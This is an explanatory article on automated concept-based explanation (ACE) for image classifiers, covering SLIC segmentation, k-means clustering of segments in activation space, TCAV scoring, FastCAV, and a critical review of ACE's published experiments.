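# Discovering visual concepts by clustering image segments in a network's activation space

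## What are concepts, activations and segments?

Concept-based explanation describes the behaviour of image classifiers through visual patterns, such as stripes, wheels or asphalt, whereas older methods use single pixels. A *concept* is a pattern that many images share, represented by a set of examples, such as thirty photos of striped things for "striped". At first, researchers had to collect these examples by hand. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced automated concept-based explanation (ACE), which finds them by cutting the images of a class into pieces and grouping the pieces that produce similar responses inside the classifier. ACE takes nearly all its parts from earlier work.

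The older methods produce saliency maps, which shade each pixel of a picture by how strongly the class score reacts to it. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed that people may learn little from these maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image that was sometimes wrong. They then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the text. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The workers were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

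### Activations and class scores

An image classifier takes an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and outputs one score per class. The layers in between each compute a new set of numbers from the output of the layer before. Most of the evidence on ACE comes from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled training photos in 1,000 classes. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, so its output has a height, a width and a number of channels, one for each filter.

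An image's *activations* at a layer are the numbers the layer outputs for that image. These numbers, listed in one row, are the coordinates of a point in the layer's *activation space*, which has one axis per number. For example, a layer with 8 × 8 positions and 1,000 channels gives each image 64,000 coordinates.

We can split the network into two parts at the chosen layer. The first part, f, turns an image x into its activations f(x). The second part, h, turns those activations into the *logit* of one class, say zebra. The logit is the raw score for that class, before any conversion to a probability. The zebra logit of an image is then h(f(x)).

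The choice of layer affects which concepts are easy to recognise from the activations. Kim and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations at different layers. Colours were easy to recognise at every layer, while people and objects became easier towards the end of the network.

### Distance as a stand-in for visual similarity

ACE works only if it is at least roughly true that images close together in activation space look alike to a person. To support this, Ghorbani and colleagues cite *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018).

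Zhang and colleagues took small rectangular pieces of images, called *patches*, distorted each one in two ways, such as blurring or shifting it, and asked people which version was closer to the original. They then checked how often various distance measures agreed with the human choices. Comparing the patches pixel by pixel agreed 63.2% of the time, and SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity, agreed 63.1% of the time. Distances computed from the activations of three ImageNet classifiers agreed between 67.0% and 68.9% of the time. People agree with each other only 73.9% of the time, so the networks closed between a third and a little over half of the gap between pixel comparison and human agreement. Networks with random, untrained weights did little better than the pixel measures, so the architecture alone does not explain the result.

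This is decent evidence, but for a weaker claim than the one ACE relies on. Zhang and colleagues compared versions of the same 64 × 64 pixel patch, a size they chose partly to keep the meaning of the image out of the judgment, whereas ACE compares pieces of different photographs. To measure distance, Zhang and colleagues normalised the activations at each position and combined several layers, while ACE takes the plain Euclidean distance in one late layer.

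A better classifier does not necessarily give a better distance. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner, 2022) found that among modern networks, including ResNets and vision transformers, the more accurate ones matched human similarity judgments less well.

Similarity is also ambiguous, whichever network is used. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle. People can answer either way, depending on what they attend to. A distance in activation space gives only one answer, and anyone looking at the resulting groups has to work out afterwards which kind of similarity produced them.

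### K-means and superpixels

Once images are points, a clustering algorithm can sort them into groups. The most common one is k-means. The user picks the number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between the points and the centres of their clusters:

minimise Σⱼ Σ ‖x − μⱼ‖²

The inner sum runs over the points x in cluster j, and μⱼ is the mean of those points. The algorithm starts from k initial centres, then alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its assigned points. Neither step can increase the total, so the algorithm converges, but the resulting grouping may not be the best one and can depend on the initial centres. Every point is assigned to a cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the data, so ACE has to deal with outliers separately.

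The same algorithm, with small changes, can divide an image into segments. A *segment* is a connected region of any shape. A *superpixel* is a small segment whose pixels have similar colours. ACE gets its segments from SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering), a superpixel method that Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) presented in *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*.

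SLIC treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. For an image of N pixels and k desired superpixels, it places k centres on a regular grid with spacing S = √(N/k). For example, a 300 × 300 image with k = 50 gives a spacing of about 42 pixels. SLIC then moves each centre to the spot with the weakest colour change in its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, so that no centre starts on an outline. Next, it repeats the two k-means steps, but compares each centre only with the pixels in a 2S × 2S window around it, which avoids most of the computation. About ten rounds are enough for most images. Finally, SLIC joins any stranded pixels to a nearby superpixel.

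The distance between a pixel and a centre mixes colour and position:

D = √(C² + m²(P/S)²)

C is the difference in colour, P is the distance in the image plane, and m sets how much distance counts relative to colour. A large m gives compact, blocky superpixels, while a small m gives more ragged ones that follow the outlines in the image more closely.

Achanta and colleagues compared SLIC with five earlier algorithms on photographs with hand-drawn boundaries. With about 500 superpixels per image, SLIC spilled over the true boundaries less than any other algorithm, and it took 0.36 seconds on a small image where one competitor took almost three minutes. ACE divides each image into only 15 to 80 segments, so those boundary results apply to it only loosely. SLIC does not use information about objects at any setting. A superpixel can cross the border between a white dog and the snow behind it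 because the colours match, and a zebra's black and white stripes can end up in separate superpixels.

### Concept activation vectors and the TCAV score

A cluster of similar-looking pieces does not show whether the classifier uses them. ACE checks this using testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that Kim and colleagues developed for concepts supplied by a person.

The analyst gathers a set of images showing the concept (Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30, from a search engine) and a set of random images, then runs both sets through the network up to the chosen layer. A linear classifier finds the flat boundary, or hyperplane, that best separates the two groups of activations. The *concept activation vector* (CAV) is the vector v that is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the concept's side. Moving an image's activations along v makes them more like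 those of the concept images.

A CAV captures whatever distinguishes the examples, whether or not that was intended. When Kim and colleagues learned a CAV from photos of CEOs and ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to it, the top three showed pinstripes.

If the linear classifier separates the two groups accurately, the layer encodes the concept. Whether the network uses the concept for its prediction is a separate matter, as Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) stress in *α-TCAV*. To answer it, TCAV measures how the class score changes when the activations move a tiny step ε along the CAV:

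s(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is a directional derivative. The gradient ∇h holds the slope of the class score along every axis of activation space, and its inner product with v gives the slope in the direction of the concept. A positive s(x) means that a little more of the concept would raise the class score for this image. (Only a little more: a derivative carries no information about what a large change would do.)

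The *TCAV score* is the share of the class's images for which this derivative is positive:

TCAV score = (number of class images with s(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

If the derivative along the CAV for "striped" is positive for 41 of 50 zebra images, the score is 41/50 = 0.82. A score near 1 means that the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, near 0 that it pushes most images away from it, and around 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

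In the experiment with captions, unlike the saliency maps, these scores closely followed the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions and correctly showed that for cabs the picture mattered more than the text.

### Random CAVs and unstable scores

The weakness is that any set of images, even a random one, yields a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images, and run a two-sided t-test on the resulting scores. A concept passes if the test rejects a mean score of 0.5. If three runs for "striped" gave 0.82, 0.79 and 0.85, the scores would be consistent and well above 0.5. Scores of 0.82, 0.31 and 0.56 would suggest that the first was due to chance.

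At one layer of GoogleNet, an ImageNet classifier, "dotted" received a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it. With 500 runs that vary little, though, even a mean of 0.52 can differ significantly from 0.5, so the test is better at rejecting meaningless vectors than at identifying important concepts. In practice, people also use far fewer runs. *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), a tool for browsing a network's concepts, trains 20 CAVs per concept by default.

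Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the same model and concept may give a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, depending on which random images are used. They prove that the variance of the CAV falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images. The TCAV score may not become more stable as N grows, because it counts only the sign of each derivative, and a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign of a derivative close to zero. Averaging over several runs helps. Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a derivative near zero counts as about half.

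Counting signs also throws away size. In the zebra example, 41 tiny positive slopes and 9 steep negative ones would still give 0.82.

The vectors themselves also have problems. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) reports that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent across layers, entangled with those of related concepts, and dependent on where in the image the concept appears. Correlated concepts can also make the TCAV score misleading. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which all vertical lines are red and all horizontal lines are green. A model that has learned only the direction of the lines can still get a high TCAV score for colour.

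### The limits of hand-chosen concepts

All of this requires someone to have already thought of the concept. TCAV can compare "striped" with "dotted" for zebras, but if the network relies on dry grass in the background and nobody collects pictures of dry grass, the analysis will miss it. Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the dumbbell class than the other concepts they tried. There was already a reason to try arms, because an earlier computer-generated picture of what activates a "dumbbell" neuron had shown an arm holding the weight, but most classes have no such hint.

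Ghorbani and colleagues object in general to having people choose the concepts. The space of possible concepts has no limit, and in some settings it is unclear what belongs in it. Each concept also requires labelling work. And people choose concepts that make sense to them, which builds their own expectations into the explanation. This last point seems the most serious, since a classifier's surprising behaviours are the ones most worth finding, and a person listing likely concepts is apt to leave them out.

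Kim and colleagues had named the automatic identification of concepts as future work. Two of them, Been Kim and James Wexler, later developed ACE with Ghorbani and Zou. ACE keeps the TCAV score but replaces the hand-picked example photos with segments of the class's own images.

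## How does ACE get from images to ranked concepts?

ACE takes a trained classifier and a set of images from one class, and returns groups of image segments ranked by TCAV score. Ghorbani and colleagues ran it on Inception-V3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, for 100 randomly chosen classes. The numbers below are for one of these classes, police vans.

### Three aims

Ghorbani and colleagues think that a precise definition of "concept" is hard to give, so they list three properties that a concept-based explanation should have:

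- *Meaningfulness.* Each example of a concept means something on its own, and different people see the same meaning in it. A single pixel fails this test, while a segment showing a wheel passes.
- *Coherency.* The examples of one concept look alike and look different from the examples of other concepts.
- *Importance.* The concept matters for predicting the class, by whatever measure of importance the analyst chooses. (Ghorbani and colleagues call this "saliency", but they mean the weight of a concept for a whole class, not of a pixel in one picture.)

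"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" presents the ranked list of concepts as a starting point. ACE does not require the concepts to account together for the model's predictions, an omission that later work addressed.

Meaningfulness and coherency depend on human judgment, but no person takes part in ACE until its output is ready. Ghorbani and colleagues explain that a person could instead go through the images, cut out only the meaningful pieces, group similar ones and discard the strays. ACE automates this work, but each step falls short of what a person would do in a different way.

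### Cutting up the images

Ghorbani and colleagues drew 50 random images of each class from the training set as *discovery images*. They found 50 sufficient because a class's concepts tend to recur in its images. This reasoning applies only to common concepts, since a pattern that occurs in 2% of police van photos would appear about once in 50 images, too rarely to form a group.

SLIC then divides every image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. The three resolutions are meant to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. An average segment covers about 7% of the image when there are 15 segments, 2% when there are 50 and just over 1% when there are 80, so only a fairly small object fits into one segment, and the resolutions correspond only loosely to the types of concept.

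Each image yields at most 15 + 50 + 80 = 145 segments, and the class at most 50 × 145 = 7,250. Every spot in an image belongs to three segments, one at each setting, so the segments are not all separate pieces of evidence. A van's wheel might share a segment with the bumper at the coarse setting, have its own segment at the middle one, and be split in two at the fine one.

This step contributes to meaningfulness, but a neural network trained for semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category such as "car" or "road", would probably contribute more. Ghorbani and colleagues did not use such networks because they need more computation and most cannot work at several resolutions. They tried several superpixel methods and chose SLIC for its speed and performance. They accept that some segments are meaningless and others mix several objects, and rely on the later steps to remove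 these segments. They suggest that future work choose the resolutions separately for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city street.

### Turning segments into points

Most image classifiers accept pictures of one fixed size, so ACE has to enlarge the segments first. The paper describes this step in two ways. In the main text, Ghorbani and colleagues resize each segment without preserving its aspect ratio, which would stretch a long, thin bumper into a square. In the appendix, they pad the segment with grey of value 117.5, which they describe as the default zero value of Inception-V3.

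The paper does not spell out the method, but most likely ACE places each segment in the smallest rectangle that contains it, fills the rest of the rectangle with grey, and stretches the rectangle to full size. Padding alone would not distort the bumper, and stretching alone would leave the corners around an irregular segment unfilled. Anyone reimplementing ACE has to choose a method, and the choice affects what the network receives, because an average segment at the finest setting has to grow about nine times in each direction to fill the frame.

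ACE then runs each enlarged segment through the network up to "mixed_8", a layer near the end, and treats the segment's activations there as a point in that layer's activation space. Ghorbani and colleagues looked at distances in several layers and chose this one as the best compromise between comparing textures and comparing objects. They publish no measurements comparing the layers.

In these experiments, Inception-V3 is both the model under study and the measure of similarity. This is useful because an explanation of the network should group segments the network represents similarly. But coherency is meant to capture what looks alike to people, and segments the network represents similarly may not look alike to people. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE is limited by the segmentation, the clustering and the removal of outliers, and "above all" by the reliability of the network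 as a similarity metric.

### Clustering and trimming

K-means sorts the class's points into K = 25 clusters. With 7,250 segments, the average cluster has 290 members. K is the same for every class, however varied its images are. Ghorbani and colleagues also tried two other clustering algorithms and report that k-means gave the best results, but they don't state how they judged this.

ACE removes the outliers that k-means leaves in each cluster by keeping only the 40 segments nearest to the centre. The reasoning is that a segment far from the centre is either meaningless or belongs to a concept too rare to form a cluster. For example, asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so its segments should form a tight group. If grass appears in only one picture, its few segments will end up at the edge of some other cluster and be trimmed.

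At most 25 × 40 = 1,000 segments remain, so trimming can discard more than 86% of the segments. Each ACE concept is the dense core of a cluster, and its examples look more uniform than the full cluster.

The trimming rule also keeps the 40 nearest segments however far they are from the centre, so a loose cluster of unrelated segments still yields 40 "examples". A limit on distance would catch such cases, but it would need a threshold that works for all classes. The rule doesn't remove overlapping segments either, so the same wheel, cut out at two resolutions, can take up two of the 40 places.

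### The cluster filter

Next, ACE removes whole clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues say they remove three types but describe only two: clusters whose segments come from one or a few images, and clusters with very few members. As an example of the first type, a single photo with a lot of grass may yield enough similar grass segments to form a cluster, although grass is not typical of the class.

They then give three conditions, and a cluster survives if it meets any one of them. With 50 discovery images, these are:

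- its segments come from more than 25 images;
- its segments come from more than 12.5 images (so at least 13), and it has more than 50 segments;
- it has more than 100 segments, from however many images.

A cluster of 90 van-wheel segments from 20 images would meet the second condition and be kept. A cluster of 45 police-logo segments from 22 images would fail all three conditions, even though the logo appears in more images than the wheels do. Counting segments favours anything that covers a lot of the picture, such as a large background.

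The published order of the steps cannot be quite right. In the appendix, the trimming to 40 comes first and the filter second, but after trimming no cluster can have more than 50 segments, let alone 100. Only the first condition could ever apply. The cluster sizes must therefore be counts from before the trimming. (Whether the same goes for the number of images is less clear.)

On that reading, the filter is quite weak. The average cluster has up to 290 segments, almost three times what the last condition requires, so the filter removes only clusters that are much smaller than average. It can also miss clusters drawn from a single image, which it is supposed to remove. One image can supply 145 segments, so a lawn that fills 70% of a photo would give a little over 100. If k-means put them all in one cluster, that cluster would pass the filter. This is probably rare, since there are only 25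 clusters for the whole class.

The README of the code that Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) released as *ACE* explains the program's main options but not the filter, so it does not settle the question. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), which presents a successor to ACE, also simplifies the rule. It accepts every cluster with more than 50 segments and cites Ghorbani and colleagues for this, but in the original, 50 segments are enough only if they come from at least 13 images. Two papers described as following ACE may therefore use different filters.

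The filter selects patterns by how common they are, which does not directly serve any of the three aims. The assumption is that rare patterns are not very informative about the class. That may be true of the class as a whole, but a watermark in 3 of the 50 photos could still determine the prediction for those three. Because the filter comes before the ranking, such a pattern never receives a score, and the user cannot know it was there.

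### Ranking the clusters

TCAV then uses the remaining clusters, at most 25, in place of hand-picked photos. Each cluster's segments are the examples of one concept, and ACE ranks the clusters by their TCAV scores for police vans, highest first. Only this step measures importance, and Ghorbani and colleagues point out that another measure could replace the TCAV score.

The ranking also gives some protection against failures in the earlier steps. Some clusters were incoherent, but none ranked among the five most important concepts for any of the 100 classes.

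In the paper, Ghorbani and colleagues do not state how many CAVs they trained per cluster. In the README, they recommend comparing each concept with more than 20 sets of random images, and their example uses 40. Kim and colleagues typically did 500 runs, but even 40 means training 1,000 CAVs per class for 25 clusters. Ghorbani and colleagues also do not say whether they drop clusters whose scores could be due to chance. By contrast, Huang and colleagues' ConceptExplainer runs ACE on many classes, removes the concepts that fail a t-test on their TCAV scores and then groups similar concepts from different classes.

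The random sets described in the README may introduce an error. They are folders of ordinary images, whereas the concept examples are enlarged segments, probably with grey corners. If the program compares them without further processing, the linear classifier can separate them partly by the grey corners and the blur from enlargement, and the CAV will reflect that difference as well as the concept, such as asphalt or wheels. All the clusters of a class would share this problem, so it may affect their ranking less than their absolute scores.

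Patterns with a TCAV score near 0 consistently lower the class score, and ACE puts them at the bottom of the list, below patterns that have no consistent effect. Someone looking for the causes of wrong predictions may therefore find the bottom of the list as interesting as the top.

### What the user receives

The program saves a text report and the example segments of each concept. The figures by Ghorbani and colleagues show the four highest-ranked concepts of a class, with three random example segments for each and the source photo under every segment. For police vans, the tyres and the police logo rank high, but the asphalt does not.

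ACE does not name the concepts, so the user has to look at the examples and decide what they have in common. The original photos help, since an enlarged grey segment could be road, sky or paintwork. The list can also contain apparent duplicates. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues do not know whether the network represents the three differently or whether they should be merged into a single "ocean" concept. A user who sees all three near the top could easily overestimate how much of the ranking is about the sea.

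The ranked concepts describe a class, so they do not show which concepts decided the prediction for a single photo. To find out why the network mistook a van for an ambulance, a person then has to match the segments of the van's photo to the concepts.

ACE also needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used on a classifier that is available only through its predictions. To use the program on their own classifier, users have to supply functions that return the activations at a chosen layer and the gradient of a class's logit with respect to those activations.

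The example command in ACE's released code does not reproduce the published experiment. It runs ACE on the zebra class of GoogleNet at the layer "mixed4c", while the published experiment used Inception-V3 at "mixed_8". The program supports both networks but includes only GoogleNet's weights. Results obtained "with ACE" may therefore come from a different network and layer than the paper's, even if the user ran the code unchanged.

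### FastCAV, a cheaper way to compute the vectors

Training a thousand CAVs per class takes time, especially for recent networks, whose layers can have more than a million activations per image. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) computes a simple average instead of training a linear classifier.

The usual classifier for CAVs is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the concept examples and the random images, and only some of the points, the *support vectors*, determine where this boundary lies. FastCAV skips the search and computes

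v ∝ μ_c − μ

where μ_c is the mean activation of the concept examples and μ is the mean over the concept examples and the random images together. The result is then scaled to length 1. If both sets are the same size, μ lies halfway between μ_c and the mean of the random images, μ_r, so

v ∝ μ_c − (μ_c + μ_r)/2 = (μ_c − μ_r)/2

The vector points from the average random image to the average concept example. Unequal set sizes change its length before scaling, but not its direction.

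The two methods can give different directions because an average doesn't reflect how the activations are spread around it. Fisher's linear discriminant, an older way of separating two groups, accounts for this spread. Its direction is Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r), where Σ describes the spread within the groups. If the activations spread equally in all directions, Σ doesn't affect the direction, and Fisher's solution is the same as FastCAV's. The SVM's solution is the same as Fisher's applied to the support vectors alone. So the three directions agree if the spread is equal and nearly all points are support vectors.

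Schmalwasser and colleagues found that in a late layer of ResNet50, another ImageNet network, 77% of the concept examples and 98% of the random images were support vectors. Equal spread in every direction is a much stronger assumption, as they concede, and real activations are unlikely to satisfy it exactly. The case for FastCAV therefore rests mainly on how well it performs in practice.

They compared the two methods on eight ImageNet classifiers, using 60 images per concept from Broden, a collection of labelled visual patterns, and 60 random images. FastCAV was up to 63.6 times faster than the SVM and 46.4 times faster on average. For Inception-V3, averaged over its layers:

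| | FastCAV | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Computation time | 0.4 s | 44.7 s |
| Accuracy in separating concept from random images | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Similarity of CAVs learned with different random images | 0.80 | 0.34 |

The similarity between a FastCAV vector and an SVM vector for the same concept was 0.90. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

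The absolute times are less certain than the ratio. In a smaller rerun on the same network, Schmalwasser and colleagues report 0.013 seconds per CAV for FastCAV and 1.366 for the SVM. Depending on which figures apply, computing the thousand CAVs of one ACE class would take between 23 minutes and 12 hours with the SVM, and between 13 seconds and 7 minutes with FastCAV.

The higher similarity between runs partly follows from how the vector is constructed, so it doesn't by itself show a remedy for the unstable CAVs that Wenkmann and Garreau warn about. The concept mean is the same in every run and only the random images change, whereas each run trains a new SVM with a procedure that is itself random. A stable vector can still be wrong, for instance if the grey corners of the segments shift the mean.

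Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried FastCAV inside ACE, on Inception-V3 at layer "mixed_7a". They say they chose this layer to follow Ghorbani and colleagues, so it is probably another library's name for "mixed_8". For the lionfish class, both versions ranked a concept of striped patches highest, with a TCAV score of 0.78 for FastCAV and 0.73 for the SVM. Other classes gave similar pictures and scores.

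This is a comparison by eye on a few classes, and the similar patches are weak evidence because both versions find their candidate concepts with the same procedure. FastCAV is used only after clustering, so only the concepts' scores and order can differ. Counting how often the two rankings agree over many classes would test the replacement properly. Schmalwasser and colleagues also recommend at least 60 examples per concept, while ACE's published settings keep at most 40.

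## What did ACE's own experiments show?

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 ImageNet classes and tested the concepts it found. They used two questionnaires to find out whether people saw the concepts as coherent and meaningful. To test whether the concepts were important to the network, they altered images and measured how often Inception-V3 still recognised the class.

### Finding the odd one out

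To test coherency, the researchers showed 30 people sets of six images and asked them to pick the one that was conceptually different. This design comes from research on topic models, which sort words into themes. Each person answered four practice questions and then 30 more, 15 using ACE's concepts and 15 using hand-labelled concepts from Broden.

People found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts (14.9 of 15 questions on average) and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones (14.6 of 15). Guessing would give 17%. People made about 3 mistakes in 450 answers for ACE's concepts and 12 in 450 for the hand-labelled ones, a difference too small to show that ACE's are more coherent. Both sets of questions were so easy that the test could not distinguish good concepts from very good ones.

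The task's difficulty depends mostly on the intruder, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not say how they chose it. A piece of sky is easy to spot among five tyres, even if the tyres look quite different from each other. The user study for *CRAFT* (2022), a later method that uses square patches instead of superpixels, was stricter because the intruder came from another concept of the same class.

A user of ACE has to tell apart the concepts of one class in the ranked list, which seems to be much harder. In a 2025 user study from *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, people matched a highlighted image region to one of five concepts from the same class. With ACE's concepts they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The study used a different task and network, so this result does not refute the 99%, but it does suggest that the 2019 questions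 were easy.

Near-duplicate concepts may be part of the difficulty. In *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, Bianchi, Campi and colleagues ran a similar matching game with their own method and CRAFT. They suggest that people scored lower on CRAFT partly because some of its concepts overlapped. ACE also produces overlapping concepts, such as its three kinds of sea. A patch of calm water would be hard to spot as the intruder among patches of wavy water.

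A correct answer also does not show which difference the person noticed. In the intruder test from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), for example, one picture was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. Two people could pick it for different reasons and disagree about what the other pictures have in common.

Finally, Ghorbani and colleagues do not say how they selected the 15 concepts, which are a small sample of the 2,500 that ACE could return for 100 classes. If one in ten of ACE's concepts were incoherent, even a random sample of 15 would contain no incoherent concepts about a fifth of the time.

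### Choosing and naming concepts

The second questionnaire, on meaningfulness, had 19 questions, and the first four were again practice. In each question, 30 participants chose the more meaningful of two options. One option was four segments of the same concept, together with the photos they came from. The other was four random segments from images of the same class. The participants chose the concept 95.6% of the time (14.3 of 15 questions), compared with 50% for guessing.

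This is good evidence that ACE's groups are better than random groups, but that is a weak standard. Four similar segments look more like a deliberate set than four unrelated ones, even if none of them means much on its own, so the test measures coherency at least as much as meaningfulness. A reviewer of the ACE paper had objected that these two aims are poorly defined and do not fit together well, since cars, for example, are a meaningful concept but can look very different from one another. The random segments may also have been especially poor. If Ghorbani and colleagues drew them evenly from all three resolutions, about 90% came from the two finer settings, where the average segment covers 2% of the image or less.

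The participants then described their chosen option in one word, which is a harder test. On average, 56% (55% in a figure caption in the paper) used the most frequent word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most frequent words. For one concept, 19 of the 30 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

Ghorbani and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts have consistent meanings across people. The example supports a weaker conclusion, since nearly everyone saw that the segments had to do with people but they disagreed about whether the concept was a whole person or a head. This difference matters for the explanation because a network that responds to faces will behave differently on a photo of someone's back than one that responds to people in general. One-word answers also hide some disagreements and create the appearance of others, as when one person writes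 "wheel" and another writes "tyre" but they may mean the same thing.

If 56% of participants chose the first word and 21% the second, two randomly chosen participants would agree on roughly a third of the concepts, or somewhat more if agreement varied a lot between concepts. That is far more than unrelated guesses would produce, but too little for one user to assume that another would interpret the list of concepts the same way. The participants also had the source photos, so the figures do not measure how recognisable the segments are on their own.

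Neither questionnaire involves the network's predictions, so a set of concepts can look convincing and still describe the network badly. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) reports this problem in many visually compelling methods that find concepts without labels. Intuition can't show whether the ranking is correct either. Asphalt's low rank for police vans seems right, and it is surprising that players' jerseys rank above the ball for basketball, but both could be correct. For carousels, the lights ranked above the seats, and few people would have a firm opinion on that beforehand.

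### Hiding and revealing concepts

To check the ranking against the network's behaviour, Ghorbani and colleagues adapted two measures from *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017), where they apply to the pixels of a single image. The *smallest sufficient concepts* are the smallest set that is enough for the network to predict the class. The *smallest destroying concepts* are the smallest set whose removal makes the prediction wrong.

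Later papers call the corresponding tests *concept insertion* and *concept deletion*. Deletion starts with the full image and hides the concepts one at a time, from most to least important. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall steeply at first and then level off. Insertion starts with an empty image and reveals the concepts in the same order, so accuracy should rise steeply at first.

Running both tests gives more information than running one, because they can give different answers about the same concept. Suppose the network can recognise a police van from either the logo or the tyres. It will still recognise the van when the logo is hidden, because the tyres are visible, and it will also recognise the van when only the logo is revealed. If the network needs both, hiding either one prevents recognition, and revealing either one alone is not enough.

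Ghorbani and colleagues used 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set, about ten for each of the 100 classes. They cut each image into segments at several resolutions, as ACE does, and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples in activation space. They then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores and recorded the accuracy. Because the images were new, the test would probably have failed if the concepts had described only the 50 discovery images of each class.

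They report two results for the five highest-ranked concepts:

- Adding only these five is enough to reach "within 80% of the original accuracy".
- Removing these five makes the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

The first result is badly worded. It almost certainly means that accuracy reaches about 80% of its original value, but taken literally it would also cover an accuracy 80% below the original, which would be a very weak result. On the likely reading, if the network classifies 75 of 100 full images correctly, it would get about 60 right with only the top five concepts visible and fewer than 15 with those five hidden.

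These are shares of images, so they do not mean that five concepts account for 80% of the reasons behind a prediction. Despite the names of the measures, they also do not show that five is the smallest possible number, because the test follows the TCAV order and does not try other combinations. Three concepts from further down the list might do as well as the top five. ACE returns at most 25 concepts per class, so the top five are at least a fifth of the list.

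The number of concepts is also a poor guide to how much of the picture is visible. Ghorbani and colleagues measured accuracy against the number of concepts and did not report the area those concepts covered. If the top five concepts include most of the van's body, we would expect hiding them to stop the network from recognising a van. The 2025 study that compared ACE with its successors instead plotted accuracy against the share of hidden pixels. In that study, which used a different network and only ten classes, ACE did little better than random on insertion.

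Another problem is that ACE's segments overlap, and overlapping segments can belong to different concepts. Hiding a coarse segment assigned to "tyre" may also hide a finer segment assigned to "bumper". Some of the damage attributed to a high-ranked concept may therefore come from hiding other concepts. Bianchi and colleagues ran deletion in two ways, hiding concepts cumulatively and hiding each one separately. The second way shows the effect of a single concept more directly, but it would not solve ACE's overlap problem.

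Every segment is assigned to some concept, so removing all the concepts hides the whole image and adding them all restores it. The ends of both curves are therefore fixed. The ranking affects only the path between them, so the most useful comparison is with other orders. Ghorbani and colleagues plotted the curves for a random order and for the reverse order, but they give no numbers for either in the text.

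Deletion also produces images that do not occur naturally. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two earlier findings about this. Work on a method called ROAR showed that accuracy falls both because important content is lost and because the network has trouble with images unlike its training data. ROAR separates the two effects by retraining the network on the altered images. Work on a second method, ROAD, showed that the shape of the hidden region can reveal the class, as when hiding a van leaves a van-shaped hole.

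The first effect could overstate the importance of ACE's concepts, and the second could understate it. Comparing with a random order helps with the first, since random deletion also leaves holes, but only if the holes are about the same size. Ghorbani and colleagues do not state what they replaced the hidden segments with. They probably used grey, given how ACE prepares its segments, but a different fill could change the curves.

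### Pasting concepts onto a blank image

Insertion leaves each concept where it was in the photo. In their last experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues tested whether the network could recognize a class without this arrangement, for example whether it would classify a picture containing only zebra stripes as a zebra. For each class, they made 100 "stitched" images by pasting examples of the four highest-ranked concepts at random positions on a blank image.

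For 20 classes, including zebras and liners, the network classified more than 80% of the stitched images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified more than 40% correctly. The paper gives the chance level as 0.001%, which is probably the fraction 0.001 with a percent sign added by mistake. With 1,000 classes, the chance level is 0.1%. This hardly changes the conclusion, since 40% is still 400 times the chance level.

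The results vary widely between classes, and the average can't be calculated from the two thresholds. If 20 classes were just above 80%, another 31 just above 40% and the rest at zero, the average would be about 28%. The true average is probably higher, but the test clearly failed often for some classes. The arrangement of the parts may matter more in these classes, or ACE may have found poor concepts for them. The experiment doesn't provide evidence for one explanation over the other.

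For some classes, a few image fragments were enough for the network to identify them, even with the fragments in the wrong places. Ghorbani and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that classifiers can do surprisingly well on ImageNet using only small local features, and that convolutional networks are biased towards texture.

However, a concept can be sufficient for the network to predict a class without being what the network ordinarily uses. A stitched image of stripes contains no legs, savannah or animal outline, so "zebra" may just be the best of 1,000 poor options. In an ordinary photo, the network might rely mostly on the animal's shape and still fall back on stripes when nothing else is available.

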